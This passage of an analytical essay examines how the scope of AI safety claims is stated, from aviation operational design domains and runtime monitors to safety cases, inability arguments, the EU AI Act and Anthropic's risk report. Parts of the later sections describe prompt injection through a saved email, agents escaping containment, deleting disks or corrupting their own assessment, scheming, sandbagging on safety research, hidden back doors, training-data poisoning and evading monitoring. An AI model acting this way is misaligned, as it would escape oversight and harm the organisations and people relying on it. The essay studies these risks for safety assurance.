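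A car engineer and an aircraft engineer who both say "ODD" may mean different things, and "operational domain" means the set of real conditions to one and a design choice to the other. Their methods differ too. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the scenario-based ODDs used in driving with its own, which starts from the data.

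EASA sets objectives for both descriptions but doesn't specify how to write them. Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose a procedure in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). They start with how people will use the system, write the OD as a table, and work out which functions the learning component performs before deriving the constituent ODD. The constituent ODD must give each parameter's range and distribution, meaning which values can occur and how often.

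The constituent ODD can be finer than the OD, and it can also be wider, because training a model on a broader range of data may make it more stable.

### Collision avoidance in PYCASX

Werner and colleagues tried the procedure on PYCASX, an experimental program that advises pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions. It imitates ACAS X, a system that looks up its advice in precalculated tables. Those tables are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers, so PYCASX compresses them with neural networks. One component gives vertical advice (climb or descend) and another gives horizontal advice (turn).

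The OD for the whole system has 37 lines. It includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, airspeeds up to 600 knots and one class of European airspace. Both aircraft must broadcast their positions using a radio system called ADS-B. The OD excludes all adverse weather.

To narrow this list for the vertical component, the team checked whether each line mattered for that component's task. They dropped latitude and longitude because two aircraft on a collision course need the same advice over Spain as over Sweden. They kept flight rules because these influence how aircraft behave, and therefore what the data look like.

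Next, the team translated the remaining attributes into the inputs the component receives. The vertical component uses only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, not their absolute altitudes. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the system looks 60 seconds ahead, so the difference can be up to 10,000 feet in either direction. This translation comes closest to meeting Ryan and McDermid's objection, because it replaces a quantity that matters to pilots with one that affects the network's output.

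The team then considered the sensors and added two lines for GPS error, one for each aircraft. From an ontology of an encounter between two aircraft, they added the pilot's reaction time. They found nothing more to add in an existing dataset for the vertical component. The finished description had 16 attributes.

Even a careful procedure leaves a lot to judgement. For a vertical collision-avoidance system, Stefani and colleagues, from the same research centre, used a grid that stopped at an altitude difference of 1,500 feet. Filling every cell would cover 15 per cent of the altitude range in this ODD.

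### What the finer description added

Werner and colleagues compare their description of the horizontal component with one from MLEAP, an EASA research project on approving machine learning. MLEAP described the same task with six numerical ranges: the time until the aircraft get too close, the distance between them, their two speeds and two angles. The new table has 18 lines, although the text counts 16 attributes. The additions fall into three groups:

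- *What the aircraft are and can do.* Both must be aeroplanes, and the pilot's own aircraft must be able to turn at 3 degrees per second or faster. The table also limits acceleration.
- *The surroundings and the people.* It names the class of airspace, the flight rules and the type of route, and adds GPS error and the pilot's reaction time.
- *Information about each attribute.* New columns give the unit, whether the ODD includes or excludes the value, which sensor supplies it and how its values are distributed.

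Some of these clearly matter. An aircraft that turns too slowly may be unable to follow the advice in time, so the best advice for it may be different. MLEAP's six ranges would also allow helicopters in the training data, and a monitor built from those ranges would not flag an aircraft in flight for being a helicopter.

Werner and colleagues fill in the distribution column only for attributes with a single permitted value, such as "aeroplane". They leave the other 11 lines blank, although EASA requires distributions and they criticise MLEAP for omitting them. They explain that the missing distributions depend on data nobody has collected yet. This explanation is awkward because they also recommend the ODD as a blueprint for collecting the data. Even their example of a useful distribution, the aircraft's turning ability, is one of the blank lines.

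Three of the table's filled lines assume conditions that no real flight meets. They set GPS error to none for both aircraft and the pilot's reaction time to zero seconds. An aircraft descending at 5,000 feet per minute drops another 417 feet if the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and Stefani and colleagues counted anything within 100 feet as a near miss. Read literally, a reaction time of zero puts every flight with a human pilot outside the ODD, which would give a developer an excuse after any collision. But because the table states the assumption, a reviewer can object to it.

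The table format can't express conditions that depend on each other or on time, so it can't set a speed limit that applies only under one set of flight rules. The team judged that its procedure fully met eight of the 11 EASA requirements it considered and partly met the other three.

PYCASX is also an easy case for answering Ryan and McDermid because its networks receive a handful of physical quantities, such as relative altitude and vertical speed, that pilots and engineers already use. A network that detects runways in camera images receives millions of numbers, and no short table can define "haze" in terms of them. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that developers often can't tell which patterns in the data a deep network relies on, and recommend trying the procedure on a more data-driven system.

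### What the next EASA paper changes

The third issue of EASA's concept paper, published as a proposal in June 2026, seems to keep the two levels, with the OD describing the system and the ODD describing the AI part in finer detail. EASA announced that this issue adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and facts). According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of the opening chapters, the issue also brings large language models into scope and shortens the component's name to "AI constituent".

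According to the same summary, EASA calls the pair a "proxy" for traceability. In conventional aviation software, engineers can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. They can't do this for a neural network's weights, so the developer instead shows that the system works within boundaries declared beforehand. That September, EASA (2026) similarly told a conference of aviation authorities that the evidence shows a system performs safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The more a regulator relies on declared boundaries, the more it matters whether they match the ones that affect the network.

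### Deriving the conditions from data

A different reply is to stop asking experts for the boundary and calculate it from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, who also work at the German Aerospace Center, start with a set of recorded states, each a list of numbers such as relative altitude and vertical speed. Their algorithm then works as follows:

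1. *Sort the records.* The developer labels each state as inside or outside the ODD and sets some of the inside states apart for later.
2. *Remove near-duplicates.* States too close together for the recording equipment to tell apart become one. The states that remain are called anchors.
3. *Put a bump on each anchor.* The bump is a bell curve that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. Where anchors are close together the bumps are wide enough to bridge the gaps, and an isolated anchor gets a narrow one.
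4. *Combine the bumps.* This gives every possible state a score from 0 to 1, its *affinity* to the ODD.
5. *Respect the known outside states.* If one of them scores above a set limit, the algorithm shrinks the bump that contributes most, and repeats this until none does.
6. *Choose a threshold.* The algorithm uses the states set apart in the first step to find a score that, say, 90 per cent of inside states will reach. A new state counts as inside if it reaches that score.

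For a single quantity x, the bump on anchor xᵢ with width σᵢ and the combined affinity are

*αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²)* and *α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).*

Suppose two anchors are at altitude differences of 200 and 300 feet, each with a width of 50 feet. At 250 feet, each bump contributes 0.61, so the affinity is 1 − 0.39², or about 0.85. At 500 feet, the affinity is about 0.0003. With a threshold of 0.5, a difference of 250 feet is inside the ODD, although nobody recorded it, and 500 feet is outside.

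The team first tested the method on invented ODDs whose true shape they knew. They compared it with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every anchor. Each method's score was the area its shape shared with the true ODD, divided by the total area the two covered together. For a banana-shaped ODD, the new method scored 0.78 and the hull 0.34. For a ring, both scored about 0.9, but the hull filled in the hole. A real ODD can have such holes, for example where a speed and an altitude are each safe alone but unsafe together.

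Results were poor in a sparse example with five dimensions. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the overlap was at most 0.03 when the standard rule set the width of the bumps, and up to 0.59 with narrower bumps. So the shape of the ODD can depend heavily on a technical setting that has nothing to do with safety.

The team used 622,110 anchors for the vertical collision-avoidance component and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and tested the method on a million new states for each. Over 99 per cent of the states that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But at the threshold meant to keep 90 per cent of inside states, it accepted only 59 per cent of those inside the vertical ODD and 46 per cent of those inside the horizontal one. The 90 per cent applies to states like the recorded ones, and the recordings did not cover large parts of the ODD.

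In another test, the team cut a region out of the vertical data. The hull wrongly accepted 55 per cent of points in that region. The new method accepted 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent once the team gave it the region's recorded states as examples of "outside".

These are good results for a method that reconstructs where the data lie, but the method never examines the neural network. Two networks trained on the same records would get the same ODD, even if one of them gave terrible advice in half of it. Christensen and colleagues state that the ODD will include unsafe conditions if the data label them as inside states, and will leave out valid conditions that nobody recorded. So the method avoids human categories but doesn't find out what the network is sensitive to, which was Ryan and McDermid's point.

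A developer could bring the described conditions closer to what the network is sensitive to by labelling every state in which it failed as "outside". That would exclude only failures already seen. Because the new scope would be chosen to leave out those failures, the developer would also need fresh data before claiming a lower failure rate.

### Can anybody read 622,110 anchors?

Readers can't tell from a list of 622,110 states whether a system suits the flights they have in mind. They can tell from a short table, though not well. The affinity scores are no easier to interpret than the list. The threshold for the vertical component was 0.9923, so a state with an affinity of 0.98 looks almost certain to be inside but is outside.

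The description is much easier to apply than to read. The same records produce the same ODD regardless of their order, and the software is public, so an outsider with the anchors and a flight recording could decide whether a case was inside the ODD before learning how it ended. A phrase like "appropriate use" rarely allows this. If a pilot or an investigator wants a reason, the program could show the nearest recorded states.

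It may make sense to use both, with a table for the people who buy and approve the system and a computed boundary for the software that monitors it. Christensen and colleagues also present their method as a supplement to expert knowledge. But the two descriptions will differ in places, and somebody has to decide beforehand which one determines whether a failure counts.

### Detecting the boundary during operation

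*Runtime monitoring* of an ODD means checking whether conditions stay inside it while the system is working. Sensors measure the conditions, software compares them with the description, and if they fall outside it, the system warns someone, hands over control or switches to a safer mode.

A computed affinity has an advantage here because it falls gradually as conditions move away from the recorded ones. Christensen and colleagues suggest graded warning zones, so that a pilot is warned before the system reaches the boundary. They tested how well the method separates states inside the boundary from states outside it, but they did not test a monitor on a working aircraft.

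False alarms could be a serious problem. If the threshold accepts 90 per cent of ordinary states, a monitor that checks once a second would raise about six false alarms a minute. The developer can lower the threshold. This did little harm in the vertical test, where nearly all the accepted states belonged to the ODD at any threshold, but elsewhere it might admit dangerous states. The developer can also ignore brief departures, but Ryan and McDermid leave open how many a system can tolerate, and waiting a few seconds to be sure is risky when a collision is 20 seconds away.

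Memory could also be a constraint. Unless developers thin out the anchors, the monitor has to store hundreds of thousands of them on the kind of computer that PYCASX compresses its tables to fit.

Ryan and McDermid add that a monitor should look for conditions the model handles badly, which may not be the ones people find difficult. A fog sensor might stop a car in fog that the car's software handles well, but fail to stop it at the meadow, where the software may make mistakes.

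Some conditions are beyond any monitor, because no instrument on board registers them. PYCASX has only two sources of information, GPS and the ADS-B broadcasts. Here is who could check some of its conditions:

| Condition | Who can check it, and when |
|---|---|
| Altitude difference within 10,000 feet | The system, continuously |
| Own aircraft can turn at 3 degrees per second | An engineer, once, before installation |
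| No adverse weather | The pilot or another instrument, since neither GPS nor ADS-B measures weather |
| The other aircraft broadcasts its position | Not the system, because it can't detect an aircraft that doesn't |
| Encounters occur as often as in the training data | An analyst, from the logs of many flights |

An aircraft without a working transmitter is outside the OD, so a collision with it wouldn't count against a claim limited to the OD. But the pilot would get no warning that the system had left its OD, and the display would look the same as on a safe flight. As with the tall people at the edge of the tractor's field, someone else has to enforce the exclusion, such as an air traffic controller who keeps these aircraft out of the airspace.

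A monitor that checks one state at a time can't detect a change in how often each kind of encounter occurs. Suppose intruders were climbing in 5 per cent of the training encounters but are climbing in 20 per cent of encounters on a new route. Each encounter is inside the ODD, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the average failure rate changes. An analyst with logs of 50 encounters could notice the change, because about ten intruders would be climbing instead of two or three.

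A distinction that no sensor, person or record can register is of little use in a scope statement. It can't trigger a handover, and nobody can use it after a failure to decide whether the failure happened inside the ODD. It may still help while the developer is collecting data. Werner and colleagues point out that a camera-based model may need training images from every kind of weather, which the team can label by hand even if nothing measures the weather once the system is in use. The labels help the team build a better model and test it in each kind of weather, but a limit such as "not in haze" still requires somebody or something on board that can recognise haze.

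## Can general-purpose models and agents be given a usable scope?

A collision-avoidance program gives one kind of advice from a handful of inputs. A general-purpose language model may write a wedding speech, check a contract and explain a blood test, for people its developer knows nothing about. When the model works as an *agent*, it also uses tools, for example to search files, run programs or send emails, and may take many steps without asking anyone.

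If a developer described a general-purpose model's scope with a grid of 200 tasks, 50 groups of users and 20 sets of tools, the grid would have 200,000 cells. Showing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent in each cell would take about 600 million failure-free trials in total, and users would probably think of new tasks before the testers had finished.

### Khlaaf's operating envelope

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain (ODD) from driving. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without a defined operating envelope. Risk combines how likely a hazard is with how bad its effects would be, and both depend on what people use the model for. There are so many possible uses that the assessment becomes "intractable". Aviation authorities avoid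 this problem by approving a particular aircraft design under particular requirements, rather than certifying vehicles in general. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

To describe a use, Khlaaf proposes five categories:

- *Application.* Khlaaf lists 17 fields as examples, including human health, law, and finance and economics.
- *Users and agents.* These include the people the model's output is about and the people whose data trained it, as well as whoever types the question. Humans who check or correct the system have nine possible roles, one of which is "warm body".
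- *Vector.* This is the part of the system where a hazard arises, such as a sensor, the training data or the user interface.
- *Protected characteristics.* There are 19, among them age, race and disability.
- *Assets.* These are the things an organisation could lose or damage, such as data, money or computing equipment.

Assessors go through the categories, think about how they might interact, and write an entry for each hazard they find. One of Khlaaf's examples concerns software that looks for skin cancer:

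| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | System design, during training |
| Hazard | The training data do not properly identify or represent some groups of people |
| Trigger | Somebody uses the software on skin that is not white |
| Application | Human health |
| Users | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
| Asset | Data |
| Possible effect | The software misses a cancer or calls it benign |

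A tester could act on this entry by collecting photographs of cancers on darker skin and counting how many the software misses. But nearly all the useful detail is in the hazard and the trigger, which an assessor has to write in their own words, while "human health" and "end user" add little.

The categories also serve different purposes. Application, users and protected characteristics can limit who uses a system and on whom, whereas vector and assets describe where a hazard comes from and what it damages. So the scheme works better as a checklist for finding hazards than as a scope statement. Applications, protected characteristics and assets alone give 17 × 19 × 7 = 2,261 combinations, but none of them distinguishes a mole from a broken leg.

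### Is "human health" fine enough?

Khlaaf calls the categories a baseline and encourages people to refine them. A developer might be tempted to stop at the baseline, though, so it still matters what a claim at that level could support.

Suppose a developer claims that a model gives a harmful answer to fewer than 2 in 10,000 health questions. The rate is 1 in 10,000 for requests for help with appointment letters and 50 in 10,000 for questions about drug doses. If 1 per cent of a customer's questions are about doses and the rest are about letters, the overall rate is about 1.5 in 10,000. If another customer asks about doses 20 per cent of the time, its rate is nearly 11 in 10,000. Both customers use the model for "human health", but the claim is true only for the first.

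"Law" has the same problem. Tests on American contracts are weak evidence of how well a model explains a Danish tenancy agreement. The category also has unclear boundaries. If a nurse asks whether she can refuse a night shift, the question could belong to health, law or employment, and a developer who had excluded law could decide which it was after seeing what went wrong.

Like other broad claims, a claim about all of human health can be refuted, but it is hard to support because a few thousand test questions can't represent everything doctors, patients and hospital administrators might ask.

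A more precise statement of scope might read "explains to adult patients in Britain, in English, what a prescribed drug is for, without suggesting a dose". An auditor could use it to classify most conversations as in or out of scope. But a patient may ask about the dose in the next message, and the model may answer, so a general-purpose model can go outside its scope in the same way as a generative medical device.

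### How recent safety cases describe context

In their review, Lee and colleagues give examples of claims for AI safety cases, including the one about summarising documents in "approved enterprise environments". Another limits a system to "text-only inputs drawn from internal data sources and used by authorised employees".

An outsider could check parts of this scope before the outcome, using records that will exist. A dated staff list would show who had authorisation, and the logs would show whether the input was text. It is harder to decide whether the input came from "internal data sources". Suppose an employee saves a customer's email on the company's drive and asks the system to summarise it. The file is stored internally but came from outside, and a stranger can hide instructions to the model in an email. If the model follows them and leaks a contract, the developer can argue that the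 input was external and therefore out of scope, while a critic can call it internal. A rule that classifies each document by who wrote it would settle this. The statement also doesn't specify a task, so on a permissive reading the employees may ask for anything.

A third example from Lee and colleagues has a more serious flaw. It is the claim that a system is safe as long as it stays within a "validated failure envelope" and moves to a safe state when it detects behaviour outside the envelope. If the envelope is defined by good behaviour, any harmful behaviour is outside it, but the system has to move to a safe state only when it detects that behaviour. An undetected harmful act would therefore not contradict either part of the claim.

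RobotCorp, the imaginary company in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, began with an even looser scope. It makes robots that work alongside people, and its chief executive wanted to use Gemini 2.5 throughout the company. The team playing the roles couldn't build a convincing safety case for that. They limited the use to a coding agent for the product development team, but enlarged the system that the safety claim describes to include the agent's software and permissions, the monitoring of the code it writes, and changes to the robots that limit the damage if bad code gets through. Even then, they narrowed the decision from deploying the agent to paying for further controls and evidence.

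The claim lasts three months. If RobotCorp moves from Gemini 2.5 to a later version, it must validate the agent again before the agent may add code to the company's products.

This scope does better on the membership test, because an outsider could check the model's version, the agent's permissions and the date. But Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers may update models without notice, so a version name may not identify what was running. Code that the agent writes in June may also injure somebody in December, after the three months have ended. The RobotCorp team lists code in products already shipped among its timing problems. RobotCorp could fix this by stating that the date the code was written is the one that counts. The exercise shows that such a scope can be written, but not that the agent would be safe within it, because the four people who worked on it for 12 weeks had no real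 evidence.

Habli and colleagues also center the safety argument on the system, with the argument about the general-purpose model it uses as one module beneath. A hospital might have one argument for a tool that drafts letters and another for a tool that suggests treatments, even if both run on the same model. The system must be sufficiently safe both inside and outside its defined context, so a developer can't avoid responsibility for a hazard just by excluding it from that context.

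They also warn that written procedures may not describe what people do. In intensive care, a nurse should have a written prescription before starting an infusion, but in an emergency a doctor may give the instruction verbally and write the prescription later. A scope that required a written prescription would be exact, but it would exclude some of the patients in most danger.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for frontier models on similar grounds. They write that safety management always begins by scoping the system and its context and identifying hazards. They object that developers of frontier models instead wait until a model exists, test it, and argue that it is safe to deploy because they found nothing wrong. An aircraft maker also tests its aircraft, but it can point to years of design decisions made to prevent accidents.

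Yet the main claim in their own example, that a "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact", doesn't specify any users, tasks or place. The example is only a sketch, and one might want a claim about catastrophic harm to hold everywhere. But the omission suggests that even critics find it hard to say what a frontier model's context is. Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both papers, so their agreement that context matters is not independent evidence.

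### Limiting what an agent may touch

It may be easier to list an agent's permissions than its tasks. Lee and colleagues include claims about permissions, such as that a system can't send commands to industrial equipment, can't connect to outside databases, or can run only tools from an approved list. A company could leave the task open ("help the finance team") but specify which files the agent may read, which accounts it may pay from and how much it may spend in a day.

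Software can enforce these limits. An agent without a password for the payroll system can't change anyone's salary, provided the restriction holds, whereas an ODD that excludes very tall people doesn't keep them out of a tractor's field. The limits also cap some harms. If the bank refuses to pay out more than £500 a day, an agent that goes wrong for three days can lose at most £1,500 through that account.

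Permissions don't prevent an agent from making mistakes in the tasks they allow. An agent permitted to answer customers' emails can still give a customer dangerous advice about a gas boiler. Permissions also depend on containment, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* cites evidence that AI systems may break out of the isolated environments in which developers run them. If a system does, its list of permissions no longer describes what it can reach.

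The paper also notes that an agent inside a company might interfere with its own assessment, for instance by shaping the review or corrupting the evidence, which is hardly a problem in driving or medicine. An agent could also make a mistake, and the paper mentions recent incidents in which OpenAI models deleted the contents of hard disks. So the membership test needs records that the agent can't edit or delete.

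### Arguing from what a model can't do

Developers have another strategy, which is to make the context matter less. If a model is unable to cause harm H under any conditions, then

*P(H | C) = 0 for every C,*

and the developer doesn't have to describe C at all. Safety engineers call this an *inability argument*. A small model that can't write a working program won't break into a bank, whoever uses it and whatever tools they give it.

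An inability claim has no vague boundary, because a single demonstration of the ability refutes it. It is most convincing when the harm requires rare skill, the model falls well short of that skill, and testers have tried hard to get the model's best performance, with tools and extra training that a determined user might also use.

An inability argument doesn't work for harms that need no special ability. Almost any language model can state the wrong dose of a drug. So the argument might rule out a catastrophe without helping a hospital show that its patients would be safe.

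The definition of a capability can also reintroduce context. Habli and colleagues discuss a Google DeepMind definition under which a model has a dangerous capability if it significantly helps a non-expert develop known biological threats, compared with other means. Harm occurs only if the non-expert has hostile intentions and access to the necessary materials. The comparison with "other means" also depends on what people can already find elsewhere. Habli and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't have the capability to produce harm on its own.

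RobotCorp ran into this problem when it tried to use a safety case from Google DeepMind. The case claimed that *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, couldn't lead to severe harm in any deployment inside Google. The argument relied on the quality of Google's oversight, which customers don't get with the model, although it looked like an inability argument. Reviewers also took "severe" to mean losses of more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. A loss of $500 million would be consistent with DeepMind's claim but 50 times RobotCorp's limit.

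Inability arguments weaken as models become more capable, because the models come closer to succeeding at dangerous tasks. When a model fails a test, this shows only that the testers couldn't get it to do the task with the prompts and tools they used. That is reassuring if the model comes nowhere near success, but much less so if it completes nine of the ten steps in an attack, since a better prompt might get it to complete the tenth. The RobotCorp paper cites a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI agent showed stealth and awareness of its situation. The paper concludes that inability arguments will probably no longer be viable for the most capable systems.

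Each time a developer can no longer rule out an ability, the scope statement has to cover conditions that it could previously leave out. If a model can't find security holes, it hardly matters whether it has an internet connection. Once the model can find them, the developer has to specify the connection, who is using the model and what monitoring is in place.

The paper recommends a practice from railway engineering to help with this. A supplier of a component, such as a signalling computer, doesn't know every railway that will use it, so it supplies *safety application conditions*, which list the assumptions behind its safety claim and the duties of whoever installs the component. A model developer could do the same, for example by stating that its safety claim holds only if a person approves every change to a program. Each customer would then write its own scope statement and check that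 it meets the developer's conditions. According to the paper, frontier developers do not currently supply component safety cases that customers could use this way.

### Do safeguards travel with the model?

A developer who can't argue that a model lacks an ability may argue that safeguards prevent people from using that ability. Whether this reduces the need to describe the context depends on where the safeguard is. Lee and colleagues distinguish between refusals trained into the model and refusals enforced by separate filters. A trained refusal remains in the model wherever it is deployed, although someone who can retrain the model may be able to remove it. A filter on the developer's servers protects only the traffic that passes through it.

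For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs classifiers, programs that check a conversation and block it if it might help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. But until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

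A claim that "classifiers block requests for help with biological weapons" was false for a large group of users with access to the models, although this doesn't show that anyone received dangerous help. A more exact scope statement would have listed each route by which people could reach a model and the safeguards that ran on it. Writing that list might have exposed the gap earlier, because somebody would have had to state which safeguards applied to contractors.

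### Purpose and capability in the EU AI Act

European law uses both strategies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation all help establish that purpose, much as they do for medical devices. The purpose largely determines whether a system is high-risk. Software for ranking job applicants is high-risk, for instance, so its provider has to manage risks, test the system and allow for human oversight. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

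A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme, so the Act defines it by its ability to perform many different tasks. Its developer must document the tasks it is intended for, the kinds of systems it can be built into, and its acceptable uses. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is a proxy for capability and doesn't depend on how the model is used.

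If a company gives a high-risk purpose to a general-purpose system that isn't already high-risk, the company takes on the provider's duties. This seems sensible because the company knows its own users and tasks, though it may know little about the model. An employer who asks a chatbot to rank job applications might fall under this rule without realising it.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Developers of general-purpose models therefore have to describe what their models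 are for now, but most of the duties that depend on a system's purpose have not yet taken effect.

### What Anthropic's risk report covers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer describes the scope of a claim about its most capable models. One section covers "misalignment in high-stakes settings", where misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The fear is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make serious harm more likely later, for example by altering the results of safety research.

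In the form *P(H | C) < r*, the claim looks like this:

| Part | What Anthropic specifies | How exact it is |
|---|---|---|
| C: models | Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, as of 15 July 2026 | Exact |
| C: use | Internal use at Anthropic, and external use | Clear but coarse, since "external" includes every customer |
| H | Catastrophic harm, mainly through eight pathways | Hard to observe, since the model may only make later harm more likely |
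| r | "Low" | No number |

The pathways include holding back effort on safety research, hiding back doors in code, poisoning the training data of later models, and escaping to outside computers. Anthropic separately claims that this list is sufficient, but it may have gaps, just as a list of driving conditions may.

Anthropic defines the models more narrowly than it did a year earlier. Its pilot report covered the older models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 but extended the conclusion to future models within "a specified scope of applicability", according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Such a scope saves the developer from writing a new report for each small update. It also applies the conclusion to models that nobody has tested, so its value depends on how well the criteria pick out models that behave alike.

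The first claim in the 2026 section is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight on purpose. This is an inability argument, and much of the rest depends on it. Anthropic reasons that its monitoring has found no severe hidden misalignment and would probably have found it if it existed. If a model could evade the monitoring, finding nothing would be much weaker evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

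Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section for METR that October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

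The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This weakens the claim more than the missing number does, because if Anthropic would probably have written "low" even when the risk was higher, the word is little evidence of the actual risk. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions. However, the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the report's argument but had no independent access to the models or logs.

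In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes the more general complaint that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that people can "cleanly" verify or falsify. Anthropic's report is structured, with eight numbered claims, and an outsider can tell which models it covers. But phrases such as "somewhat likely to be mitigated" have no agreed threshold, and some of the harms would leave little trace. Anthropic accepts that it is inherently hard to detect a model holding back effort on safety research. If a model did this for a year, the only sign might be that research went more slowly than it could have.

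## How should the level of detail be chosen?

Suppose a 70-year-old with a collapsed lung has a chest X-ray on a fixed machine. How likely is the AI tool to miss it? The developer has tested the tool on 600 collapsed lungs, and these are the misses:

| | Fixed machine | Portable machine | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 11 of 440 (2.5%) | 4 of 60 (6.7%) | 15 of 500 (3%) |
| 65 and over | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 8 of 60 (13.3%) | 9 of 100 (9%) |
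| All ages | 12 of 480 (2.5%) | 12 of 120 (10%) | 24 of 600 (4%) |

The tool misses 9 per cent of collapsed lungs in older patients but only 2.5 per cent on fixed machines, and this patient belongs to both groups. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. One case belongs to many classes with different rates, and it isn't obvious which rate to use. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, give an exact version. The problem arises when a case belongs to two classes S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and

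*P(F | S₁) ≠ P(F | S₂),*

where F is the outcome somebody wants to predict.

Anyone who writes a scope statement faces this problem when deciding which attributes to mention. This patient's doctor will worry about the tool if the developer breaks the results down by age, but will probably trust it if the developer breaks them down by machine.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For this patient, that might be older patients on fixed machines, where the tool missed one of 40. But at 95 per cent confidence, one miss in 40 is compatible with any miss rate from about 0.1 to 13 per cent, which includes both 2.5 and 9 per cent. If 40 cases are too few, the doctor has to go back to one of the two wider classes. Reichenbach's advice doesn't determine which, because neither class is inside the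 other.

Roth and Tolbert discuss a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only ten paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians, and the question is whether Alfred, the only Canadian scout, paid. These numbers imply that he did, although the puzzle is meant to have no clear answer. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so someone was counted twice, and only Alfred belongs to both groups. Data about how classes overlap can therefore settle a case that the separate rates for each class leave open, though real data rarely do so this neatly.

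Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions has its own version of the reference class problem. People usually see it as a problem for the view that probabilities are frequencies. But a doctor who treats probability as a reasonable degree of belief, for instance, still has to decide which facts about the patient should shape that belief.

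Hájek argues that part of the problem goes away if we accept that probabilities are always conditional. This patient then has no single true miss rate, only a rate given the patient's age, a rate given the machine, and so on. Safety claims of the form P(H | C) < r are already conditional in this way. But Hájek concedes that someone still has to decide which of these rates to act on.

Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about predictions for many people at once. Suppose the developer predicts misses from age alone and a hospital predicts them from the machine alone. They disagree about older patients on fixed machines, but somebody can test the tool on that group. In 200 more collapsed lungs from these patients, the tool should miss about 18 if the developer is right and about 5 if the hospital is. At least one of them will have to change its prediction. Roth and Tolbert argue that by repeating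 this process, people can avoid having two equally well-supported models that differ substantially for a large share of the population. The process doesn't settle the miss rate for one particular 70-year-old.

A developer could use the same idea to look for missing distinctions by asking two experts to divide the cases independently, then testing the groups on which their predictions differ most.

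### Four criteria for adding a distinction

*ODD Change Management*, an article by the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, reports that engineers have no guidance on how much detail to put in an ODD. The institute sells help with this decision, so it has a reason to stress the lack of guidance, but standards bodies and regulators also leave the choice largely to developers.

The available guidance and accident reports support four criteria. A distinction is worth adding if it plausibly changes the risk, somebody can observe it before or during use, the developer can gather evidence about it, and someone can act on it. No single source lists all four, and each criterion can lead to the wrong choice.

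The level of detail should depend on risk because every distinction costs money, and money spent on one that makes no difference to safety is wasted. Stefani and colleagues therefore divide an attribute more finely where small differences matter more for safety. The MHRA asks makers to document the benefits and risks of dividing patients into subgroups. The FDA's reviewers ask whether a specific use brings new risks.

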